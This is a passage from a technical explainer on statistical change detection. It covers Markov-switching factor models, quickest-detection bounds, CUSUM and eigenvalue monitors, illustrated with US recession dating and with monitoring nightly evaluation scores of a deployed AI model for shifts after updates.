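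Urga and Wang state this condition explicitly for a panel with two factors. If only the second factor's loadings switch, that factor has to stay away from zero every night. Strictly speaking, a normally distributed factor violates the condition, since over enough nights it comes arbitrarily close to zero. "One observation" therefore means one observation on a night when the factor whose loadings switch is not close to zero.

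Some changes in loadings fail the condition on every night. Suppose an update doubles every metric's response to caution. A night with one unit of caution in the new regime then looks the same as a night with two units in the old one. Only the wider spread of the scores over many nights reveals the change, and it provides at most 0.8 nats of information per round, however many metrics there are. Barigozzi and Massacci exclude this case as well, by requiring that no reversible recombination of one regime's factors turns its loadings into the other's.

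The two papers differ over an update that removes a factor, so that the metrics stop responding to caution. Barigozzi and Massacci's condition allows this, because the regimes then have different numbers of factors. Urga and Wang's condition rules it out, because the old loadings can reproduce any data the new regime generates. The only evidence of the change is that estimated caution stays close to zero night after night. With old loadings of 0.5 and an error variance of one, this evidence is worth 1.1 nats per round for a hundred metrics and 3.4 for ten thousand. That is enough to separate the regimes over a long panel, but it grows only with the logarithm of the number of metrics, so one round would rarely be conclusive.

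### When the average scores change

An update may also change the average scores without changing the loadings. Suppose one metric's average moves by δ standard deviations. If tonight's score is x standard deviations from the old average, the log-likelihood ratio is δx − δ²/2. After the change, x is δ on average, so the information per round is δ²/2.

If the changes across the panel do not resemble the old loadings, these amounts add up to ‖d‖²/(2σ²), where d is the list of changes. This total again grows in proportion to N. Such a shift is easier to detect than a change in loadings because it is visible every night. Mathematically, it is like a new set of loadings on a factor that always equals one.

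The situation is quite different if the changes follow the old loadings exactly. Suppose the update makes the assistant more cautious by μ units on average, with the same list of loadings λ as before. Caution already varies from night to night with variance ω². The best estimate of tonight's caution from the scores is the weighted average λ′x_t/‖λ‖², where ‖λ‖² is the sum of the squared loadings. This estimate equals tonight's true caution plus an error with variance σ²/‖λ‖². The rest of the scores behave the same in both regimes, so the estimate contains all the evidence. Its variance is ω² + σ²/‖λ‖² in both regimes, and its average differs by μ. The rule for a single metric then gives

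information per round = μ² / (2(ω² + σ²/‖λ‖²)) = μ²‖λ‖² / (2(σ² + ω²‖λ‖²)).

Adding metrics increases ‖λ‖², so the measurement error σ²/‖λ‖² shrinks towards zero. But ω² doesn't shrink, so the information per round cannot exceed μ²/(2ω²), however many metrics there are.

If each metric has a loading of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.75, and average caution rises by one of its own standard deviations, five metrics supply 0.31 nats of evidence per nightly round, twenty supply 0.43, a hundred 0.485 and a thousand 0.499. The limit is 0.5 nats, or odds of 1.65 to 1, which is why Urga and Wang say that even a large panel cannot consistently identify a switch in the factor mean alone. Further evidence can come only from more nights, and at 0.5 nats per round, it takes about twelve nights to reach the required 6 nats.

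Detection takes even longer if caution persists from one night to the next, because a second cautious night then adds less information. If caution follows a first-order autoregressive process with correlation φ between successive nights, the information per night is multiplied by (1 − φ)/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.5, that leaves a third of the information, so the delay rises from twelve rounds to thirty-six.

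### A worked example with pass rates

Suppose each metric is a pass rate of 80% on 200 test items, with errors independent across metrics and rounds. An update lowers every pass rate by 2 percentage points, and the monitor already knows this pattern. Each pass rate has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.83 points, so the drop is 0.71 standard deviations and each metric supplies 0.71²/2 = 0.25 nats per round.

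| Shift | Nats per round | Rounds to reach 6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metrics drop 2 points | 1.25 | about 5 |
| 20 metrics drop 2 points | 5 | usually 2 |
| 100 metrics drop 2 points | 25 | 1 |
| Common factor moves by one standard deviation, any number of metrics | at most 0.5 | about 12 |

These are averages, and the evidence in a single round varies. When the average is I nats, the standard deviation is √(2I). With twenty metrics, the first round averages 5 nats with a standard deviation of 3.2, so it reaches 6 nats about 38% of the time. Two rounds are enough more than 80% of the time. With a hundred metrics, the first round is enough more than 99% of the time. If nothing has changed, a round with a hundred metrics averages 25 nats against the new regime, and the chance of a false alarm from 6 nats in its favour is about one in 170,000.

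The large panel saves time but not grading. Each graded item supplies 0.00125 nats, so the company needs about 4,800 items to reach 6 nats, however it divides them among metrics. With five metrics, it grades 1,000 items a night and needs five nights. With a hundred, it grades 20,000 in one night, about four times as many as the alarm needs. Five metrics with 4,000 items each would do just as well, provided the update lowers those five.

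The speed also depends on the pass rates having no common factor. A factor for general ability would produce the same kind of uniform drop. Suppose such a factor normally moves all hundred pass rates together, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The same 2-point drop then provides 0.49 nats per round instead of 25, and the alarm takes about twelve rounds instead of one.

The monitor regains much of its speed if the drop varies slightly between metrics. Suppose the drops average 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points across metrics. The general factor can't account for these differences, which alone supply 2.5 nats per round if the monitor knows them in advance. Adding the 0.44 nats from the uniform part reduces the delay to about two rounds. So for a large panel, the size of the drop matters less than how far its pattern departs from the usual one. Correlated errors, which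 this example leaves out, can also delay the alarm a great deal.

Dividing 6 nats by the information per round gives only a rough estimate of the number of rounds needed. It ignores overshoot, since a monitor can't stop in the middle of a round and the total usually ends up above 6 nats. It also assumes that the filtered probability is at its minimum when the change occurs, but earlier evidence has usually raised it above that.

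### How close is the filter to the fastest possible alarm?

The aim of quickest-detection theory is to find the alarm rule with the shortest delay for a given limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the main results. Albert Shiryaev studied the case in which a change has a fixed chance q of arriving in each round and is then permanent. He proved that the best rule is to track the probability that the change has already happened and raise the alarm when it first crosses a threshold. No other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

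The probability in Shiryaev's rule is the filtered probability of the Markov-switching model, for a new regime that the system never leaves. With the staying probability p set to 1, the filter's prediction and reweighting steps are the same as Shiryaev's. In terms of odds, each round's update is

new odds = likelihood ratio × (old odds + q) / (1 − q).

The match isn't perfect in practice. Barigozzi and Massacci rule out regimes that the system never leaves, because their theory requires both regimes to keep recurring. Urga and Wang's theory covers a single permanent break in the panel, but their algorithm requires every transition probability to be above zero. A company could set p just below one and have almost the same rule. The proof of optimality also takes as given how the scores behave before and after the change, which a real monitor has to estimate.

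Shiryaev's original result assumes that rounds are independent once the date of the change is fixed. Evaluation scores may violate this assumption, for instance if a model's caution persists from one round to the next. Ford, James and Molloy (2020), in *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models*, proved that Shiryaev's rule is still exactly optimal when the data come from a hidden Markov model. Their proof builds the change into a larger hidden Markov model. The result doesn't make Urga and Wang's filter optimal for persistent factors, because their filter leaves the persistence out of its likelihood.

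### The delay formulas

Let α be the highest acceptable probability that the alarm comes before the change, and let I be the information per round. As α approaches zero, the shortest possible average delay is

delay ≈ |log α| / (I + |log(1 − q)|),

and Shiryaev's rule achieves it. *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) derives a limit of the same form for hidden Markov models, with the long-run average of the evidence in place of I.

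The second term in the denominator arises because a change becomes more likely to have happened with each round, even without any evidence. At q = 0.01 this adds only 0.01 nats per round, so the delay is close to |log α|/I unless the scores are almost uninformative. If the scores contain no information, Shiryaev's rule with a threshold of 0.8 still raises an alarm after 161 rounds, because a change has probably happened by then. If a filter allows the system to return to the old regime, its probability for the new regime settles, without evidence, at that regime's long-run share of rounds, so it raises no alarm as long as that share is below the threshold.

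Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of one standard deviation in a single stream, with q = 0.01. This is the same problem as detecting a one-standard-deviation move along a perfectly measured common factor, which gives 0.5 nats per round. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions, using the simulated false-alarm probability as α.

| Alarm threshold | Probability of a false alarm | Delay from the formula | Simulated average delay |
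|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.9% | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.56% | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.999 | 0.056% | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00056% | 23.7 | 27.6 |

The formula underestimates the delay by three to four rounds throughout, mainly because it leaves out the extra time needed when the odds start low. This error shrinks relative to the delay as delays get longer, which is all an asymptotic formula is meant to ensure. The formula correctly predicts how much longer detection takes when false alarms are made rarer. Making them ten times rarer should add 2.3/0.51 = 4.5 rounds, and it does in the last rows of the simulation. With a hundred independent pass rates and 25 nats per round, the same improvement would add a tenth of a round. The company could raise its threshold from 0.8 to 0.99999 and still catch the drop in the first round about 90% of the time.

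At the threshold of 0.8, the rough method gave a delay of twelve rounds, while the simulation gave an average of 6.9. Part of this difference comes from how delays are counted. Veeravalli and Banerjee count an alarm in the first round after the change as a delay of zero, and they also count every false alarm as zero. If we leave out the false alarms and count the first round as one, their average rises to about nine.

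The other three rounds come from effects the rough method ignores. Veeravalli and Banerjee's more precise formula adds the average overshoot, which lengthens the delay. It also accounts for the filter spreading probability over several possible change dates, which gives better starting odds than 1 to 99. For a change in the first round, the formula gives a delay of 10.3 rounds. A later change takes less time to detect, because the filtered probability has usually risen a little by then.

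The simulation also has fewer false alarms than its threshold of 0.8 would imply. If every alarm came at exactly 0.8, 20% would be false. Because of the overshoot, the probability of a shift averages about 0.88 when the alarm comes, so only 12% of alarms are false.

### Without a prior chance of change

Shiryaev's rule needs a value for q, and a company may not know how often its supplier changes the model. CUSUM, the running total that the statistician E. S. Page introduced, doesn't require q. Its false-alarm measure is the average run length, γ.

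Gary Lorden worked out in 1971 how fast such a rule can be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains, Lorden's measure of delay is deliberately pessimistic. It takes the average delay under the least favourable history of scores before the change, and then the least favourable date for the change. As γ grows, the shortest possible delay by this measure is

worst-case delay ≈ log γ / I,

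and CUSUM with a threshold of log γ achieves it. Later work showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

An average run length of 5,000 rounds between false alarms requires log 5,000 = 8.5 nats of information. In the pass-rate example, collecting that much takes about seven rounds with five metrics, two with twenty and one with a hundred. Detecting the one-standard-deviation move along the common factor takes about seventeen rounds. These delays are a little longer than the earlier ones because the standard for false alarms is different, but both calculations divide by I, the information per round. A hundred metrics therefore help only if they raise I.

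Both formulas also assume that the shift stays the same size as the company tightens its limit on false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) instead studies changes that become harder to distinguish from normal behaviour as γ grows. In that case I falls as γ grows, so the delay can grow much faster than log γ.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting the token in a reply where a language model starts to make things up, using 33 features of each token. The paper's estimate is 3.5 nats per token after the onset. For an average of γ = 100 tokens between false alarms, the bound on the delay is therefore log 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. This limit applies to any detector, but the formula is exact only as γ grows, and 100 is small. The estimate also treats the 33 features as independent. If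 many of them measure the same thing, the true figure could be much lower and the delay correspondingly longer.

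## How fast and how reliable has it been on real data?

On simulated panels, the model detects a new regime almost immediately. On US economic data from 1980 to early 2020, it missed one of the five recessions, took about six months to detect the others, and gave two false alarms for every correct one.

### Simulated panels

Urga and Wang simulated 100 series over 300 dates, with the factors accounting for half of each series' variance. They tried four patterns of regimes: the actual sequence of US expansions and recessions since 1945, a single permanent break, a break that later reverses, and a random Markov chain. When the loadings of both factors switched, the smoothed probability jumped to one as soon as the new regime began and dropped to zero as soon as it ended. Between these changes it had only a few brief, mild spikes, fewer than the unsmoothed probability had.

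Results were worse when only one of the two factors had switching loadings, but improved again with 200 series. Moderate correlation in the errors made little difference. The paper plots these results but doesn't give average delays or false-alarm rates. The algorithm also estimated its parameters from the whole panel, including the dates after each switch.

Barigozzi and Massacci used simulations to test how well their method estimates transition probabilities. The rarer regime covers a quarter of the dates and has a 0.7 probability of continuing from one date to the next. With one factor per regime, 100 series and 250 dates, the average estimate of that probability was 0.64. With two factors per regime and correlated errors, it was only 0.38, which would mean that the regime lasts 1.6 rounds on average instead of 3.3. A filter using that value would drop a correct alarm too easily. Doubling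 the number of series raised the estimate only to 0.41, but doubling the number of dates raised it to 0.65, so a longer record helps more than extra metrics in estimating how long regimes last.

In a check on data with a single regime, the model gave that regime a probability of 97%. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often the other regime's probability would cross an alarm threshold on a single night, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. In another simulation, only the persistence of the factor changed between regimes, and the algorithm found no switching. The method would therefore probably miss an update that only made an assistant's cautious spells last longer.

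### The recession test

Urga and Wang then applied their model to 106 monthly US series covering output, jobs, housing, prices and financial markets. The test began in February 1980 and followed the month-by-month procedure described earlier, with the alarm at 0.8 and the all-clear at 0.2. They got better results from the first 50 series alone, with six factors in each regime.

The table shows how many months the 50-series model took to detect each turning point. For comparison, it also shows the delays for Chauvet and Piger's four-series model and for the National Bureau of Economic Research committee that officially dates US recessions.

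| Turning point | Official committee | Chauvet and Piger | Urga and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, February 1980 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Recession, August 1981 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Recession, August 1990 | 9 | 7 | missed |
| Recession, April 2001 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Recession, January 2008 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| **Average for recessions** | **7.4** | **8.6** | **6.25** |
| Expansion, August 1980 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
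| Expansion, December 1982 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Expansion, April 1991 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| Expansion, December 2001 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Expansion, July 2009 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| **Average for expansions** | **14.8** | **6.2** | **5.4** |

The delays include about a month for publication, since each month's figures come out when the month ends. The shortest possible delay is therefore one month, and a six-month delay means the model needed six observations.

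The averages make the model look better than it was. Its 6.25-month average excludes the 1990 recession, which the model missed. For the four recessions it caught, the committee averaged 7.0 months and Chauvet and Piger averaged 9.0. The model's lead over the committee is therefore 0.75 months, and all of it comes from the two recessions of the early 1980s.

The one-month delay for the 1991 expansion is also doubtful. The model missed the 1990 recession, and Urga and Wang's list of false recessions shows one ending in October 1989 and the next beginning in 1993, so the model was not signalling a recession in 1991 that could have ended. Excluding the 1991 delay, it took an average of 6.5 months to detect an expansion, compared with 6.25 for Chauvet and Piger.

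The model would have detected the pandemic recession from only one observation, the data for March 2020, which was available in April. But it kept signalling a recession until August, and signalled another from February to May 2021 that the committee does not recognise.

Urga and Wang's test also used today's revised figures, which nobody had at the time, arguing that revisions have little effect on recession dating. Michaillat (2025), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, gives an example where revisions mattered a great deal. In January 2002, the published figures for gross domestic product (GDP) gave no clear sign of a recession, but by the end of that year the revised figures showed output falling for three quarters in a row in 2001. However, *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) tests 4,356 indicators built from GDP figures as they stood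 at the time, and concludes that these contain substantial information about turning points.

Besides the problem of revisions, the test relied on hindsight in two ways. Each month, the algorithm started from the official recession dates up to the month before, although the committee announces those dates many months late. And in 1980 nobody could have known that the first 50 series would do better than all 106.

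### False alarms

Between 1980 and February 2020, the model detected four real recessions and signalled eight false ones, which lasted from one to five months. It also signalled one false expansion. Two-thirds of its recession alarms were therefore false. If its probabilities had been accurate, no more than about a fifth of the alarms at the 0.8 threshold would have been false. Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 gave similar results, which suggests that most of the false alarms were not borderline cases.

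"False" here means only that the committee did not declare a recession. The model detects changes in how the series move together, and some of these may have been real but not recessions. An operator of an AI system would face the same ambiguity, since an alarm might reflect a real change that nobody cares about.

Eight false alarms in 40 years is one in about 60 observations. At that rate, a nightly monitor would give a false alarm every two months and an hourly one every two and a half days.

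Even an accurate probability doesn't settle when to raise the alarm. Engelund (2026), in *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models*, sets a cost b for a false alarm and a cost c for each unit of delay, and looks for the rule that minimises

b × (probability of a false alarm) + c × (average delay).

Engelund's main example is a stock whose long-run volatility may have changed. The best threshold depends on current volatility, because the data are more informative when volatility is low. A fixed threshold such as 0.8 is therefore not generally the best choice when a hidden factor affects how informative each observation is.

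### Why six observations instead of one?

In theory, one observation is enough to detect a switch if the panel is large and all the series switch together. The US data fall short of this. Reaching a probability of 0.8 takes about 6 nats of evidence, so a six-month delay implies about one nat per month. The fifty economic series therefore supplied about as much information as four of the independent pass rates in the earlier example, each falling by 2 points.

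The limited number of series is probably not the main reason. *Regime-Switching Models for Disaggregated Data* (Qin and Qu, 2026) simulated series modelled on the components of US GDP, but halved the size of each shift. Its model has no factors. Each series has its own average and variance in each regime, and all the series switch on the same date. The average gap between the filtered probability and the truth (zero or one) was 0.156 with 5 series, 0.070 with 20, 0.037 with 40 and 0.004 with 100. So a hundred series with independent errors are nearly always enough to identify the regime if they all switch together.

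Using 94 real data series, Qin and Qu's model found all six US recessions between 1972 and 2019, including the one in 1990, but it dated only one onset exactly. It was one quarter late for three of the others, two quarters late for 2008 and three for 1973. These dates come from smoothed probabilities, which use data from the whole sample, so the model was late even with hindsight. It dated five of the six recoveries exactly. Qin and Qu suggest that downturns spread gradually from one sector to another, while recoveries happen in most sectors at once.

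Some series don't switch at all, or switch for other reasons. Urga and Wang suspect this is why 50 series did better than 106. If the parameters were known, an irrelevant series would add no evidence. But the algorithm has to learn the regimes from the panel, and series with their own patterns can lead it to divide the dates differently.

Detection also depends on the size of the movement. A change in loadings is visible only when the factor is far from zero. The factor may still be near zero early in a mild recession, but it was certainly far from zero in the spring of 2020, when US unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months. Changes are also harder to detect when the factors are weak, meaning that they explain little of each series. The factors explained half of the variance in the simulations, but only about a fifth in a panel of US price series that Barigozzi and Massacci studied.

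### Which regimes does it find?

Barigozzi and Massacci applied their method to three US datasets. They used the full sample each time, so the results measure accuracy but not delay.

In the monthly returns of 49 industry stock portfolios from 1969 to 2021, the rarer regime covered about a fifth of the months. It matched the official recession dates in 80% of months, but about two-thirds of its months fell outside recessions, and it missed about half of the recession months.

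The second dataset had 126 macroeconomic series from 1959 to 2024, taken from the public database that Urga and Wang also used. The model agreed with the official recession dates in 77% of months, which Barigozzi and Massacci regard as a good result. However, only 12% of months were in recessions, so a rule that never signalled a recession would have been right 88% of the time. The reported error rates imply that the model flagged fewer than a quarter of the recession months, and that only one in six flagged months was in a recession. Urga and Wang's better results may be due in large part to their choice of series and to starting the algorithm from the official dates.

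The third dataset, 142 consumer price series, produced regimes that had little to do with recessions. The model put every month from March 1996 onwards in the same regime, with calmer and less persistent inflation. Of the three examples, this shift is the closest to an AI update that permanently changes behaviour, and it shows that the method can find a lasting change as well as a recurring one.

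### Fewer, better-chosen series

Recent work on detecting recessions in real time often uses less data. Michaillat's algorithm, which is not a Markov-switching model, uses only the unemployment rate and the job vacancy rate, both of which statisticians barely revise. In a simulated run using only past data for training, it detected all six recessions since 1978 with certainty, on average 4.8 months after they began. It gave one false alarm, in 2023–2024. Urga and Wang's model took 5.2 months on average for the five recessions it detected, including the pandemic recession.

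Michaillat's algorithm tried 95,832 ways of combining the two series and kept only rules that classified every past recession in the training data correctly. The rule it used from 1995 to 2022 still mistook the 2023–2024 slowdown for a recession. A company that tunes its alarm on past model updates could get false alarms in the same way.

Another common shortcut is to reduce the panel to a single factor first. *Tracking the economy at high frequency* (2025) does this and then fits a switching model to the factor's average. This model is easier to estimate, but like any model in which only a factor's average switches, it loses the main advantage of a large panel.

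### What carries over to AI scores

Delays counted in observations apply to AI monitoring better than delays counted in months. If a nightly evaluation round were as informative as a month of US data, an alarm would take about six nights on average. A company can also repeat a doubtful round the next morning, whereas economists can't rerun a month, and it can make its rounds more informative by adding test items.

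The harm from irrelevant series carries over to AI monitoring too, so a company should choose its metrics for the changes it wants to catch, before seeing how well each choice performs. Averaging all the metrics into one score isn't a safe alternative. When Qin and Qu added their 100 simulated series into a single total, the average error rose from 0.004 to 0.063, because summing doesn't reduce the weight of the noisier series. In the real data, their model essentially missed the 2001 recession when applied to total GDP, but found it when applied to 30 GDP components.

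Behaviour shifts in deployed AI systems may not start as slowly as recessions do. When a provider replaces a model all at once, every test in the next round runs on the new version, so any changes appear together. A gradual rollout, which sends a growing share of requests to the new version, would look more like the start of a recession.

Recessions also resemble one another, and Urga and Wang's panel already contained three by 1980, so the model had examples of the regime it was trying to detect. A company watching for the effects of a new update may have no earlier examples of the change it is trying to detect.

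## What if the new behaviour has never been seen before?

The one-round alarm compares tonight's scores with the known patterns of the old and new regimes. Just after an update introduces a regime for the first time, the company knows only the old pattern. AI suppliers usually replace a model with one that has never run before, and they may never bring the old model back.

In a two-regime model fitted before the update, the second set of loadings describes whatever minor difference the EM algorithm found among the old rounds. After the update, neither regime matches the new behaviour, so the filter shifts probability towards the one that fits the new scores better, which may well be the old regime. The company therefore has to refit the model as new rounds come in, and refitting only helps once there are enough of them.

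### How many rounds does a new regime need?

The theory doesn't apply to a regime that has just begun, because Urga and Wang require a regime to cover a lasting share of the rounds, and Barigozzi and Massacci require it to recur.

Adding more metrics does little to help us learn each loading faster. In Urga and Wang's theory, the error in an estimated loading shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds in that regime. In the earlier example, an update changes loadings from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, and the error standard deviation is one. Even if we knew each night's caution exactly, the typical error in a new loading after n rounds would be about 1/√n. That is 0.28 after 13 rounds and 0.16 after 40, compared with a change of 0.3.

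Urga and Wang conclude from their simulations that each regime should have at least 40 observations. Forty rounds take less than two days with hourly testing, almost six weeks with nightly testing and nine months with weekly testing. In one simulation with 500 series and only 50 dates, 13 observations were enough for the smoothed probabilities to track the regimes well, although the unsmoothed ones clearly deteriorated. This doesn't mean that an alarm could come after 13 rounds, because the smoother used later dates and the simulation supplied the correct transition probabilities. The new loadings were also unrelated to the old ones, which is a more drastic change than most updates would cause.

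Short regimes also make the EM algorithm less reliable. For a random Markov pattern in which the rarer regime had 72 dates, two random starts were normally enough, and fifteen gave good results in every simulated dataset. The business-cycle pattern, with only 45 recession dates, needed up to thirty starts. A monitor that refits every night has to repeat these starts each time, and its probabilities may jump just because the algorithm has converged to a different solution.

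The method works much better in hindsight, because the rounds before and after a permanent break then each make up a substantial share of the data. In Urga and Wang's simulations of such a break, five random starts were always enough to find it. A company investigating complaints several months after an update could use the model to date the change, even if the model had given no useful warning at the time.

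### How many regimes are there?

Suppose the panel covers three versions of an AI model, A, B and C, but the monitor allows only two regimes. If A differs most from the others, Barigozzi and Massacci's argument implies that the algorithm will put A in one regime and merge B and C in the other, which will have enough factors to describe both versions. The regime probability then stays the same when C replaces B, so the monitor raises no alarm.

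The total number of factors sometimes reveals a neglected regime. If every regime has the same number of factors, two regimes have an even total, so an odd total suggests a third regime. An even total doesn't rule out neglected regimes, because four regimes would also have an even total.

Urga and Wang's criterion, the average log-likelihood minus a penalty for each regime, can be used to choose the number of regimes. The company finds the best number of factors per regime for each possible number of regimes, then compares the results. The criterion gives the right number of regimes in a large enough panel, but it is far too slow to serve as an alarm. Suppose there are 100 metrics and 365 nights in the old regime, and the penalty for an extra regime is 0.01, as in the earlier example. The log-likelihood is averaged over every score in the panel, so n nights of new behaviour must supply more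 than 0.01 × 100 × (365 + n) nats, whereas the filter needed only 6 in total. This takes 16 nights at 25 nats per night, as when a hundred independent pass rates all drop by 2 points, and 105 nights at 4.5 nats per night, as in the loadings example.

Barigozzi and Massacci leave a formal test for a second regime to future work, for two reasons. If there is only one regime, the probabilities of moving to and from a second one have no meaning, and the usual theory of likelihood-ratio tests does not apply. Statisticians have solved this for small models, but in a large panel a second regime adds new loadings for every metric, so the number of restrictions to test grows with the panel. Tests for large factor models avoid that problem by using the factors instead, but they only work if the variable that drives the regimes is observed, and here it is hidden.

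### Checking against the old regime alone

An alarm can test whether tonight's scores still fit the old regime, for which the company may have months of data, without having to identify the new one.

The simplest version removes the part of tonight's scores that the old factors can reproduce, divides each remainder by its error standard deviation, and adds up the squares. With a hundred metrics and independent normal errors, the sum averages about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. If a hundred independent pass rates drop by 2 points, or 0.71 standard deviations each, the average rises to 150 on the first night, which is 3.5 standard deviations above normal. If the company averages two nights' scores before squaring them, the gap grows to 7 standard deviations. Not knowing the pattern in advance therefore delays detection by about one night.

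Not knowing the new behaviour in advance delays detection much more when only the loadings change. In the example with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2, the unexplained part adds an average of 9 to the sum. Averaging the scores over several nights doesn't help, because caution is sometimes above normal and sometimes below, and the deviations cancel out. The company has to add up the nightly sums, and the excess takes about 22 nights to reach three standard deviations. A monitor given the new loadings would need two or three nights.

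### Watching the next eigenvalue

After a change in loadings, the leftovers have the same pattern every night, apart from their size and sign. This pattern can help detect the change, but a sum of squares ignores it. *Sequential testing for structural stability in approximate factor models* (Barigozzi and Trapani, 2018) looks for a new shared pattern of this kind.

The method uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the scores vary along each principal component. If the old regime has r factors, the r largest eigenvalues grow with the number of metrics, while the (r + 1)th stays bounded until the structure changes.

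Suppose a monitor tracks 100 metrics that share one factor, with loadings of about one and an error variance of one. An update then replaces the loadings with an unrelated set. The monitor computes the covariance matrix over the last 100 nights, so n nights after the update, the window contains n new nights and 100 − n old ones. The data in the window now appear to have two factors, and the second eigenvalue is about 1 + n. It rises until half the nights in the window are new, then falls back to 1 by night 100. If the monitor misses the change in loadings during this period, it will not detect it later. If the update instead adds a factor and leaves the old one in place, the second eigenvalue stays high.

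The estimated eigenvalue is noisy. With 100 metrics and 100 nights, independent errors alone push the largest noise eigenvalue to about 4, although its true value is 1. No usable formula describes its distribution when nothing has changed, so Barigozzi and Trapani rely only on its being small before a change and large after one. Each round, they take these steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the last m rounds and take eigenvalue r + 1.
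2. Divide it by the average eigenvalue and by a power of N, chosen so that in large panels the result shrinks towards zero without a change and grows with one.
3. Draw N random numbers from a normal distribution and count how many fall below √2 divided by this result, and how many below −√2 divided by it. After a change, both cut-offs are near zero and each count is about half. Without a change, one count is close to N and the other close to zero.
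4. Repeat the draws using the outcome of step 3, which reverses the two cases. The final number averages one when nothing has changed and becomes very large after a change.
5. Add up the excess over one across rounds, and raise the alarm when the total crosses a rising boundary.

The boundary caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the same strict standard Moen uses. A drawback of the random draws is that two companies with identical scores could get alarms on different nights.

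Barigozzi and Trapani simulated 100 series in which all the loadings changed at once and the factors explained half of the variance. The table shows how often the monitor detected the change before the window passed the change point, and the median delay of those detections. The monitor's cap on false alarms was 10%.

| Factors before the change | Detected, 50-round window | Detected, 75-round window | Detected, 100-round window | Median delay in rounds, 100-round window |
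|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 93% | 95% | 21 |
| 2 | 66% | 95% | 95% | 29 |
| 3 | 1% | 81% | 95% | 37 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 87% | 60 |

When nothing changed, only 4% to 8% of the simulations had a false alarm in 750 to 950 rounds of monitoring, whereas Urga and Wang's model gave a false alarm about once every 60 months on real data. But the detection delays are long for such a drastic change. With one factor and independent errors, a filter that knew both sets of loadings would get about 50 nats of evidence from an average round, so it would usually need only one round to detect the change.

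A longer window makes the eigenvalue estimate more accurate, but the new rounds make up a smaller share of it. In theory, the delay is at least of the order of √m, however many metrics there are. Smaller changes are even harder to detect. If loadings moved from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, the second eigenvalue would peak at about 3, which is difficult to distinguish from noise in a 100-night window. A change confined to a few metrics may never show up.

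The method can handle other kinds of change with small adjustments. If the company measures each score as a difference from its old average, a lasting drop in many scores looks like a new factor. To detect a factor that disappears, Barigozzi and Trapani suggest checking whether eigenvalue r falls. Larger errors in individual metrics do not trigger the alarm, but errors that become correlated across many metrics can, even if the system's behaviour hasn't changed.

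In another test, on 224 series of US industrial production covering 527 months from January 1972, the monitor used a 60-month window and raised two alarms. The first, in August 1983, came near the start of a long period of steadier growth, and the second, in March 2008, came early in the financial crisis. The monitor raised no alarm for the recessions of 1990 and 2001, although it was running during both, so it seems better suited to detecting lasting changes than temporary ones.

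After each alarm, the monitor had to collect 60 new months of data before it could start again. Although it needs no data from the new regime, it does need a long, uninterrupted run of data from the old one. If a system is tested nightly and updated monthly, even a 50-round window would always contain a change.

### More information from a grid of scores

If a company runs the same tests in many languages, it can make the eigenvalue less noisy without a longer window. *Online Change-point Detection for Matrix-valued Time Series* (He, Kong and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to tables of scores.

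To detect a change in how the tests move together, they first combine the columns using the language loadings. With 100 tests, 20 languages and two language factors, this reduces each nightly round's table from 2,000 scores to 200. They then watch the first eigenvalue beyond the known test factors. Combining the languages averages out much of the noise. In theory, for a window of m nights, the noise relative to the signal is of order 1/√m if the scores are treated as one long list, but about 1/√(20m) for the combined table. A 100-night window could therefore be as accurate as a 2,000-night window on the list. The theory gives only the rate at which the noise shrinks, not its exact size, and the gain depends on the errors in different languages being nearly independent.

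He and colleagues also simplify the randomisation by adding one normally distributed random number to a transformed eigenvalue. The result averages zero until a change raises it. The monitor still needs a training period without a change, and the eigenvalue still falls back once the window contains only rounds from after the change.

### Models that add regimes as they go

An infinite hidden Markov model doesn't fix the number of regimes. For each new observation, it compares the regimes it already has with the possibility of a new one. It also keeps the parameters of old regimes, so it can detect when one returns.

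A new regime's parameters are still unknown, so it allows for a wide range of values. An extreme observation therefore fits a new regime better than any existing one, and the model can add a false regime to account for it. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,500 simulated observations with three true regimes, replacing about 1% of the observations with extreme values. The standard model created more than 30 false regimes. On an evaluation panel, a server failure or a broken grading script could have the same effect.

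Their remedy has two parts. The model gives less weight to observations far from its prediction, and it decides on the regime once per batch of observations instead of after each one. They prove that the first part isn't enough, because a single extreme value can still create a regime. On the simulated data, the two parts together gave these results:

| Model | Precision | Share of true regime changes found | Average delay, in observations |
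|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 36% | 0.2 |
| Down-weights outliers only | 53% | 34% | 0.0 |
| Down-weights outliers and decides in batches | 96% | 100% | 3.4 |

The first two models switch regimes constantly and miss most of the real changes, so their short delays are no advantage. Larger batches give fewer false regimes but slower detection, and the best size depends on the data. On Microsoft share-trading data, where regimes changed quickly, tuning led to a batch size of one, which removes the protection against false regimes.

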